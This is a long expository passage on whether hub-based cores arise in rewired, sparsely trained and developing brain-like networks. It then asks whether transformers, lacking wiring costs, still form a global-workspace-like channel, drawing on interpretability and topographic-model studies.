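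The table gives two of Jarman and colleagues' measures. Coreness is near 1 if a network divides cleanly into a core and a periphery.

| τ | Coreness | Degree assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random rewiring) | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.88 | −0.47 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.91 | −0.51 |

All networks with τ above 0 were small worlds. At low τ they were highly modular and had no hubs. At high τ some nodes had as many as 70 links, but modularity was lower than in random networks. The networks with a strong core had clearly negative assortativity, which supports the earlier caution against reading negative values as evidence against a core.

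Shanahan's hypothesis requires modules and a core together. Jarman and colleagues found both in a narrow zone around τ = 5, with about 52% of the steps random. They compare the core of these networks to a global workspace and the modules to its autonomous clients. Even in this zone, some runs gave mostly modular networks and others mostly centralised ones. They acknowledge that a brain would probably need some active process to stay there.

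### Rich clubs in rewired networks

Rentzeperis and van Leeuwen (2020), in *Adaptive rewiring evolves brain-like structure in weighted networks*, gave the links different strengths and tested for a rich club. Their networks had 100 nodes and 912 links and went through 4,000 rewirings. Two of the networks had the same small-worldness, 3.4, although one was modular (Q = 0.70) and the other was centralised around a few hubs (Q = 0.22).

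The normalised rich-club coefficient was above 1 over some range of degrees in every regime. The range was widest in the transition zone. It was narrowest in the centralised networks, probably because their hubs have so many links that they almost inevitably connect to one another, even after shuffling. The strongest links were not concentrated in the rich club, and Rentzeperis and van Leeuwen cite an analysis of human brain data that found the same pattern.

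The coefficient was also high in the modular networks, where degrees stayed close to the average. But a large module can look like a rich club. Suppose 100 nodes form four modules of 19 and one of 24, with every possible link inside each module and none between them. The nodes in the largest module have 23 links each, and the rest have 18. With a cut-off of 18, only the largest module remains. All its possible links exist, compared with about 28% expected from the degrees, so the coefficient is about 3.6 even though these nodes don't connect to any other module. The participation coefficient would reveal this, but the study does not report it.

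Other versions of the model use synchrony instead of a spreading signal. Each node's activity fluctuates chaotically under the influence of its neighbours, and nodes gain links to others whose activity matches their own. *Adaptive rewiring in nonuniform coupled oscillators* reports that clustering rose fivefold while paths became less than 15% longer, and that the rich clubs contained 8% to 28% of the nodes. In *Symbiotic relationship between brain structure and dynamics*, small-world structure also developed from a regular lattice. The researchers infer that hubs emerged during rewiring, because the starting lattice had none.

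### Adaptive rewiring with a distance cost

Jarman, Trengove and colleagues (2014), in *Spatially constrained adaptive rewiring in cortical networks*, added distance to the synchrony version. They spread 500 nodes evenly over a sphere, with 10% of the possible links, and gave each pair a cost:

cost = |xᵢ − xⱼ| × S(dᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two nodes at rewiring, and S is a function of the distance between them. At each step, the algorithm picks a random node and finds the partner with the lowest cost. If the two are not yet linked, it links them and removes the first node's highest-cost link.

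Because the cost is a product, close synchrony can make up for distance. Suppose one pair of nodes is 3 units apart and differs in activity by 0.01, and another is 0.5 units apart and differs by 0.1. If S is the distance, the long link costs 0.03 and the short one 0.05, so the long link is preferable. If S rises exponentially with distance, the long link costs about 0.19 and the short one 0.065.

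*Adaptive rewiring* (2024), a review by researchers who work on the model, reports that with the linear cost, the modules occupied separate regions of the sphere. Most links were short, but a few long ones remained and formed a rich-club core between the modules. The exponential cost separated hubs more strictly from the other nodes, and a logarithmic cost, which penalises long links less, made the distinction less clear.

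A model can limit connection distance with a cutoff instead of a cost. *Symbiotic relationship between brain structure and dynamics* also describes networks in which only the closest 40% of node pairs could link. Clustering and path length developed much as they did without the limit.

Supporters of wiring economy can reasonably reply that adaptive rewiring without neuron positions cannot explain why most of the brain's links are short or why its modules occupy compact regions. A distance cost produces both features. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018), a review, argues that small-world structure can arise from spatial limits on wiring. The rewiring rule may also rest on an unstated spatial assumption. A real neuron can connect only to cells that its fibres reach, so it cannot compare its traffic with every other neuron and choose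 the best partner.

In the synchrony models, a rich club forms with or without a distance cost, so the cost seems to affect where the hubs are and which links join them more than whether hubs form.

### A "connective core" in directed networks

Rentzeperis, Laquitaine and van Leeuwen (2021), in *Adaptive rewiring evolves brain-like structure in directed networks*, used directed links and adopted Shanahan's term for the result. One of their two rules rewires a node's outgoing links and produces convergent hubs, which receive signals from many nodes. The other rewires incoming links and produces divergent hubs, which send signals to many nodes. With either rule alone, a few nodes held most of the links after only 200 rewirings.

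When the researchers used both rules equally, they obtained convergent hubs that collect signals, divergent hubs that send them out, and intermediate nodes on the paths between the two. They call the hubs and intermediate nodes the connective core. Some random rewiring was needed to join the core to the rest of the network. When at least 40% of the steps were random, more than 90% of the ordinary nodes had a path to a hub, and more than 90% could receive signals from one.

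The comparison with Shanahan is apt because a workspace has to both collect signals and broadcast them. But the evidence that this is a core in Shanahan's sense is incomplete. The researchers showed that the intermediate nodes were more densely linked than random sets of ordinary nodes, but they did not test the links between hubs. They say the hubs form a dense subnetwork "by definition", although hubs need not link to one another. They also did not measure modules, so it is unclear whether the hubs connect processes that would otherwise be separate.

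*Functional and spatial rewiring principles jointly regulate context-sensitive computation* later replaced the random rewiring steps with ones that favour nearby nodes. This had much the same effect on the number of hubs, but the core failed to form slightly more often.

### Hubs from sparse training

Artificial networks can also develop hubs through sparse evolutionary training (SET). In its original form, SET adds connections at random, and units have no positions. Zhang and colleagues combined SET and other rewiring methods with a wiring cost, and their version of SET favoured new connections between nearby units.

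Every unit is then equally likely to gain a connection, but some units lose a larger share of their connections than others. Suppose each unit gains four connections per round. A unit with useful connections might lose 10% of them per round, so it will settle at 40 connections, where gains and losses balance. A unit that loses 40% per round will settle at 10.

The data can create such differences. A blank pixel at the edge of a handwritten-digit image carries no signal, so a new connection from it keeps its starting weight of zero and SET soon removes it. Connections therefore build up on the pixels in the middle of the image, although SET does not use distance.

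SET's developers reported in 2018 that layers that started with random connections evolved towards a scale-free pattern, in which most units have few connections and a few have very many. Cannistraci–Hebb training, a later method, chooses new connections based on the pattern of existing ones, so it can reinforce structure that has already formed. Its developers have extended it to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, mainly to match the performance of dense networks with far fewer connections.

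Neither good performance with few connections nor a scale-free pattern is evidence of a core. A fair test for a core would compare the links between hubs in adjacent layers with those in shuffled networks where each unit keeps its layer and its number of connections.

The strongest defense of wiring economy is that these networks have no wiring penalty, so a unit with many connections only has to be useful for the task. In the brain, links between hubs also have to be useful enough to justify the wire they need. Hubs can form in sparse training because some units are more useful than others, but this doesn't explain why a brain would keep hubs that need so much wire.

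### Early birth and later hub status

Growth can produce hubs without any traffic or task. Suppose nodes join a network one at a time, and each links to five earlier nodes at random, or to all of them if there are fewer than five. When the network has 100 nodes, the tenth to arrive will have about 17 links on average, the fiftieth eight or nine, and the ninetieth five or six. Older nodes have more links because they had more time to receive them. They are also densely linked to one another. The first ten nodes always have 35 of the 45 possible links among themselves, or 78%, whereas their degrees alone would predict a little over a third. This growth creates a small rich club, but no modules for it to connect.

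Diez, García-Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity of the adult human brain with sequential neurogenesis of circuits*, looked for a similar effect of age in the human brain. They divided the brain into 18 circuits and estimated the day after conception on which each circuit's first neurons form. The estimates range from day 28 for the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, to day 54 for the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. They then mapped the links between 2,566 smaller regions using scans of 184 adults.

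Regions that formed earlier were more central in the wiring. The correlation was −0.44 between a region's date and its centrality, and −0.54 between a circuit's date and the average strength of its links. Diez and colleagues call this "the older gets richer" and cite related evidence from animals, including mice, in which certain early-born neurons of the hippocampus act as hubs. Regions with similar dates were also more likely to link to each other.

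The dates are least certain for the cortex, which contains 1,894 of the 2,566 regions. Diez and colleagues had no precise human data for it, so they extrapolated from other animals and assumed a gap of two days between one lobe and the next. They gave all regions of the frontal cortex the same date, and did the same for the parietal, temporal and occipital cortex. The correlation therefore does little to explain why one part of a lobe is a hub and another is not.

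It also does not fit the human rich club very well. Six of the 12 regions that van den Heuvel and Sporns identified are in frontal and parietal cortex, which start to form on days 48 and 50 by these estimates. Only four of the 18 circuits start to form on day 48 or later. The trend reversed when centrality was measured by activity instead of wiring. Those that formed later were more central, with a correlation of 0.34 for regions and 0.78 for circuits. A workspace has to influence activity across the brain, so the reversal makes it harder to treat the oldest hubs as its core.

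Early birth may also matter partly because of distance. Diez and colleagues note that the embryo's brain is 3 to 5 mm long when neurons of the locus coeruleus begin to form, and 27 to 31 mm long when many cortical neurons do. An early fibre can cross the brain while it is still small, then lengthen as the brain grows. Later fibres have to grow farther, through stiffer and more crowded tissue. Diez and colleagues also suggest that wiring cost and a central position help early regions become hubs. Timing therefore adds to the wiring economy explanation as much as it offers an alternative, because it changes how far a connection has to grow when it first forms.

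### Crowding at synapses

Physical limits on growth can also work against hubs. In a model by Fukushima (2026), in *Analytically tractable model of synaptic crowding explains emergent small-world structure*, each new synapse makes the next one harder to form. A neuron considers possible inputs one at a time. If it already has r inputs, it accepts the next with probability

P = e^(−αr)

where α sets the strength of the crowding. In one of Fukushima's examples, α is 0.77 and there are 500 neurons. A neuron without inputs always accepts the first. With three inputs it accepts the next about 10% of the time, and with eight only about 0.2% of the time.

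Neurons with few inputs catch up, while those with many almost stop gaining them. By a rough calculation, neurons in this example have about eight inputs on average, and most are within one or two of that. Fukushima proves that the variance in the number of inputs stays bounded however large the network gets, while the average grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The number of outgoing links varies about as much as in a random network. The model therefore has no convergent hubs, and its divergent hubs are no larger than chance would produce.

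Fukushima places the neurons in space and considers each neuron's nearest candidates for connection first. Most links are therefore short, and the number of links is roughly inversely proportional to their length. Rewiring some links as shortcuts gives high clustering with short paths and leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. No rule penalises distance directly, but considering the nearest candidates first has much the same effect. The resulting network is another small world without strong hubs, and it does not support the idea that crowding creates a core.

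### Hubs that researchers build in

Some networks have hubs because researchers put them there. Wang and Wang (2023), in *A Versatile Hub Model For Efficient Information Propagation And Feature Selection*, start with a dense recurrent network and delete connections until 20% remain. The chance of deleting a connection depends on its length and on the sum of the two units' index numbers. The sum is squared, so if length is ignored, a connection between units 1 and 2 has a deletion weight of 3² = 9, while one between units 499 and 500 has a deletion weight of 999², or about a million. Units with low numbers therefore keep more of their connections and become hubs.

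Wang and Wang present the index term as a simplified stand-in for genes and the timing of development, so it resembles the older-gets-richer rule. The distance term made degrees more equal and raised modularity, which again suggests that distance favours modules more than hubs. The networks predicted time series and recognised digits better than randomly connected ones, which is evidence that hubs can be useful. But because training adjusts only the output and not the recurrent weights, the results don't show that learning would create hubs.

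The distinction between emergent and built-in hubs is not always clear. At high τ, adaptive rewiring amounts to linking to the best-connected node. This rule does not specify which nodes become hubs, but it makes some hubs almost inevitable. Sparse training with random regrowth is a better example of emergence, because its rule for adding connections does not favour any unit.

### Whether a limit on links is a physical constraint

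Adaptive rewiring and sparse training normally fix the total number of links, and growth leaves most pairs of nodes unlinked. Hubs in the usual sense require some such limit, because if every node links to every other, all have the same degree, although some could still have stronger links.

In a brain, the limit on connections is partly physical. According to *Adaptive rewiring*, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections, and linking every pair of neurons would take about 50 million times as many. Every synapse needs membrane, molecules and energy, however close the two neurons are. These models therefore all involve a "wiring cost" in the looser sense that Rubinov and Sporns use, which counts connections but not their length.

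In a simulation, the modeler chooses the limit on the number of links. Adaptive rewiring models keep this number constant for simplicity, although some versions add or remove links as the network develops. There does seem to be a minimum density, below which clusters form but do not last and the network stays closer to random.

Whether hubs can form also depends on the kind of limit placed on links. A limit on the network's total number of links allows hubs, because one node can gain links while others lose them. But it does not create hubs, since a random network with the same number of links has almost none. A limit on each node's links, such as one caused by crowding at synapses, prevents any node from having many more links than the others. Both limits are plausible physical constraints on a brain.

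## AI models that pay nothing for distance

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist of units and weights like the networks in earlier sections. But their units have no positions, so training cannot favour short connections over long ones. Connections are not normally scarce either, which removes much of the reason for hubs.

### One shared stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, it has 768 numbers. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Some components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others are feed-forward neurons, which work on one token at a time. As Wang explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*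 (2026), the stream that reaches any layer is an exact sum:

stream = token + position + Σ (outputs of all earlier components)

"Position" here means the token's place in the text. No term in the sum depends on where a component is, so a head in layer 1 can pass information to layer 11 as directly as to layer 2.

As in recurrent networks, swapping two feed-forward neurons of the same layer along with their weights has no effect on the output. Attention heads have even more freedom. A head takes information from the stream through a matrix W_V and returns it through a matrix W_O, and only their product matters. For any rotation R,

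(W_O R)(W_V R)ᵀ = W_O W_Vᵀ

The rotation mixes the head's internal units without changing what the head does. The number of strong connections a unit has therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so calling the unit a hub would mean little. It makes more sense to look for hubs among whole heads or feed-forward neurons.

### Counting links

Linking every pair of 100 units directly takes 4,950 links, while connecting them all through one unit, a hub, takes 99. With a budget of 500 links, direct links could join only about a tenth of the pairs. A hub would connect every pair in at most two steps and leave 401 links for modules. With a budget of 4,950, every pair could be linked directly, so relying on a hub would save links unnecessarily and make most paths one step longer.

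A transformer is closer to the second case. Each feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 small has one weight from and one weight to each of the 768 numbers in the stream. A weight of zero normally takes as much memory and computing time as any other, so removing a link saves nothing. Sparse transformers limit the number of links but not their length.

The stream also performs part of a hub's function. A hundred components can communicate through it with 100 connections in and 100 out, and each further component adds only two. Because designers build in this shared channel, there is less to gain from one of the components becoming a junction during training. The stream as a whole is a poor candidate for a global workspace, however, because everything passes through it. It can also hold many more nearly independent signals than it has dimensions, which reduces the need for signals to compete for space.

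Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, give some evidence that brain-like wiring is of little use when the length of connections doesn't matter. They imposed modular or small-world connections on recurrent networks whose units had no positions. In one version the modules had no links between them, and in two others about 10% of each unit's recurrent connections went outside its module or neighbourhood. None of these patterns was consistently more accurate than random wiring. The researchers argue that such patterns are efficient when wiring is limited, but otherwise only restrict the network. However, each unit in their spoken-digit networks had 74 connections from the input and only ten from other units, so the recurrent wiring may not have mattered much. They also did not test a pattern with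 hubs.

### Broadcast without a wiring cost

The link-counting argument removes one reason for a shared channel of limited capacity, but there may be others. Wang looked for structure in the weights of several language models by measuring how well the directions each component writes to the stream match the directions each later component reads. Among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible channels stood out. The heads formed five communities, each spanning at least eight layers. When Wang froze the output of one community of 30 heads, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated text. Freezing random sets of heads from the same layers typically removed about 2%. A transformer can evidently develop something like modules without any penalty on distance.

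The share of linked pairs roughly doubled as the number of layers between the heads increased, whereas in brains connections become rarer with distance. Wang judged each pair against others the same number of layers apart, which makes this contrast less striking. When pairs were compared with chance instead, the well-matched ones were concentrated between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later.

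Heads in the first two layers mostly broadcast, meaning that many later heads read their output. They look like hubs partly because of the order of the layers. A head in the first layer has 132 later heads that could read its output, while a head in the second-to-last layer has only 12. Heads in the same layer cannot read one another's output, so the broadcasting heads could not all be connected to one another.

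*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a transformer modified so that most units signal clearly whether some feature is present. A few units broadcast a concept to many other parts of the network. The likely benefit is that the network can compute a feature once and use it in many places. Penalizing units for being active together broke up this arrangement. One concept that had involved 562 units then depended on a single unit, and the model predicted text as well as before. Broadcasting units were therefore useful but not necessary, at least for ordinary text. Oskin did not measure whether the model became worse at combining concepts in new ways.

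The strongest evidence for a learned workspace comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each token in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated which direction in the stream makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. Only a small number of these directions are strongly active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the patterns that such small combinations can form.

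The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer, but unusually many parts of the model write to it and read from it. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

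A selective, widely shared channel can therefore develop without a penalty on distance. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it develops because a common format lets the network write an intermediate result once and reuse it in many processes. The channel consists of directions spread across ordinary units, so no unit needs to be a hub.

It is less clear how closely this channel resembles Baars's workspace. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes entry into it as all-or-none, but Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether competition for entry is as sharp as in the brain. They also point out that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and that it broadcasts within one pass through the layers, without loops. The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, but many overlap, and later analyses found only about six coherent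 ideas across all the layers.

Designers can also build a workspace into a model. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed in 2021 to connect separately trained vision and language networks through a shared space that translates between them, and a 2026 project added an explicit workspace to existing language models. The designers of such systems choose the workspace's capacity, so a limit on it need not come from wiring.

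### Functional and physical accounts of the workspace

Whether a system without hubs can have a global workspace depends partly on how the term is defined. In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues work on the assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their four indicators for global workspace theory are specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and attention that lets the system consult modules one after another. A system could have all four without an anatomical core.

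In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply a functional reading of workspace theory to language agents, programs that combine a language model with components such as memory and planning. They argue that if the theory is correct, such agents could easily be made conscious, if they are not already. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) also uses functional tests, including one for limited capacity, but treats whether a system has a workspace and whether it is conscious as separate questions.

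The capacity test is important for all these accounts because, if availability to every component were enough, the whole residual stream and any shared memory in a computer would qualify.

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the best-known neuronal version of global workspace theory, in which large cells with long fibres broadcast information. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they nevertheless take a functional view. They think the brain's physical limits probably favoured the evolution of these cells, but they call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. On this view, wiring costs may explain why a brain's workspace has hubs, but a workspace doesn't need them.

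Others think the physical details matter to the computation itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of, the way software can be separated from a computer, and that consciousness may depend on being alive. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that brains compute in a distinctive way. In their account, discrete events such as spikes occur within continuous physical processes, activity at small and large scales cannot be separated, and a limited energy supply shapes all of it.

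A wiring penalty during training would not answer these objections. The distances in an seRNN are numbers in a program, and the computer running it uses no extra wire for connections that are long on the grid. Even if such a network developed a perfect rich club, Seth could reply that it only simulates a physical limit. Someone with a functional view would ask what important feature the simulation lacks. The J-space results make it harder to argue that broadcast or selectivity is missing, but they do not address metabolism or continuous dynamics.

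The structural part of Shanahan's account is a core of interlinked hubs, which nobody has shown to exist in a transformer. But he derives the hubs from the premise that connections are costly and therefore sparse, which does not hold for a standard transformer. He also developed the account for animals with bodies that act in the world. The functional parts of the account are broadcast, the coupling of separate processes and competition between coalitions, and they do not depend on connections being costly. The J-space may provide some of the broadcast and competition, but separate processes are harder to find in a network where every component has access to the same residual stream.

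### Language models on a sheet

Several groups have arranged the units of transformers on a flat sheet to model the surface of the cortex. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) did this by restricting connections. In an ordinary attention head, a "query" from one token and a "key" from another determine how much information passes between the two tokens. Topoformer matches each key unit with a local pool of query units instead of a single one, and the layer that processes the head's output has only local connections. After training, units that responded to similar features of a sentence, such as whether it was about living things, lay close together.

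The researchers behind Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues' *TopoLM* (2024) kept all the connections and added a term to the loss:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, 1/d))

Here r is the correlation between two units' activity, d is the distance between them, and corr compares the two quantities over many pairs of nearby units. The loss is 0 if r falls off exactly in line with 1/d, and ½ if r is unrelated to distance. The model developed clusters of units that preferred verbs or nouns. It scored 0.48 for clustering, compared with 0.11 for a model without the spatial term, on a measure that is near 0 for a random arrangement and has a maximum of 1.

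Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, smoothed the weights instead of the activity. They arranged each unit's incoming weights on a sheet, blurred the sheet, and rewarded similarity between the original and blurred versions, so neighbouring units came to take similar inputs. Their language models performed about as well as ordinary ones on a grammar test and lost less performance when the researchers deleted small weights.

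Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, used a related penalty on differences between neighbouring units' weights in a transformer that classifies images. For each class of image, they selected the 16 most active units. Replacing these units' activity affected the model's answer 2.79 times as much as replacing that of 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times without the penalty. The selected units were hardly clustered, though, averaging 9.9 grid steps apart compared with 10.6 for random units. Shrinking the weights also reduces this penalty, so some of the effect may not be spatial.

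The most ambitious successor is Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took an existing model with about three billion parameters that handles images, sound and text, and placed all its layers on one continuous sheet. Training with a smoothness term like TopoLM's produced clusters of units selective for faces, voices and language, among others. Suppressing the most face-selective units in the vision part almost eliminated the model's ability to identify faces but had little effect on other categories.

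The table compares performance with and without the spatial constraint.

| Study | Test | With constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binhuraib and colleagues | Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Rathi and colleagues | Grammar (BLiMP) | 71 | 76 |
| Rathi and colleagues | Language understanding (GLUE) | 68 | 65 |
| Ranka and colleagues | Image classification | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Questions combining image, sound and text | 43.8% | 43.7% |

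The loss in performance is small in every case. With Topo-Omni, this may be partly because an adjustable linear map sits between each layer and the sheet. The map can change which unit carries which signal without changing the underlying computation much.

None of these studies reports a measure of hubs, and their constraints are not wiring costs in the sense used for seRNNs and BIMT. Rathi and colleagues treat smoothness as a convenient substitute for short wiring, reasoning that units with similar activity should be close together. That is reasonable for connections inside a module. But a connector hub links groups whose activity differs, and rewarding neighbours for similar activity neither penalises the hub's long connections nor helps preserve them.

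In TopoLM, connections between layers have no meaningful length, because the researchers shuffled the positions separately for each layer. Without the shuffling, the model reduced the spatial loss by copying the same pattern from one layer to the next. Topo-Omni's single sheet would make it possible to measure such lengths, but AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the model does not represent white matter, the long fibre tracts that join distant brain regions. The part of the model that combines sight and sound comes from the original design, so the spatial term did not give it its central role.

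A closer counterpart of the seRNN would give every attention head a position and penalise each pair of heads by Wang's measure of their match multiplied by the distance between them. It would probably also need a narrower residual stream, to make shared capacity scarce.

### The cost of moving data

In the computers that run AI models, moving data between memory and processors, or from one chip to another, takes time and energy, often more than the arithmetic does. The training loss normally leaves out this time and energy, and engineers reduce both by choosing how to divide a model among chips.

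The cost of sending data between machines sometimes affects which parts of a model can communicate. The language model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has layers with 256 specialised blocks, or "experts", and sends each token to eight of them. The experts are on several machines, and to limit traffic, the developers let each token reach at most four machines. This limit is a rule that the engineers chose, and it favours groups of experts that work together on the same machine, which is closer to a pressure for modules than for hubs.

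Layout and connectivity are linked more directly in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons. *Mosaic* (Dalgaty, Moro and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip designed for small-world networks. It consists of many small grids of memristors, electronic components that store a value as a resistance. Some memristors hold weights, and others determine which signals pass from one grid to the next. Connections are dense within a neighbourhood and sparse between distant parts of the chip.

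This arrangement saves memory as well as wire. A full table of connections among 1,024 units has 1,048,576 entries. If the units form 32 groups of 32, the tables for connections within groups need only 32,768 entries, about 3% as many, plus some more for the routes between groups. The saving grows with the size of the network, so chip designers have a reason to prefer modules with a limited number of long connections.

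Mosaic shows that physical wiring costs can make a small-world layout worthwhile in a machine. It is weaker evidence that such costs would produce this layout by themselves, because its designers modelled the chip on the brain's small-world structure. The design may also limit hubs. Each grid has a fixed number of input and output lines, which restricts how many connections a unit can have, much as crowding at synapses does in Fukushima's model. A unit connected to others all over the chip would also take up many of the scarce long routes.
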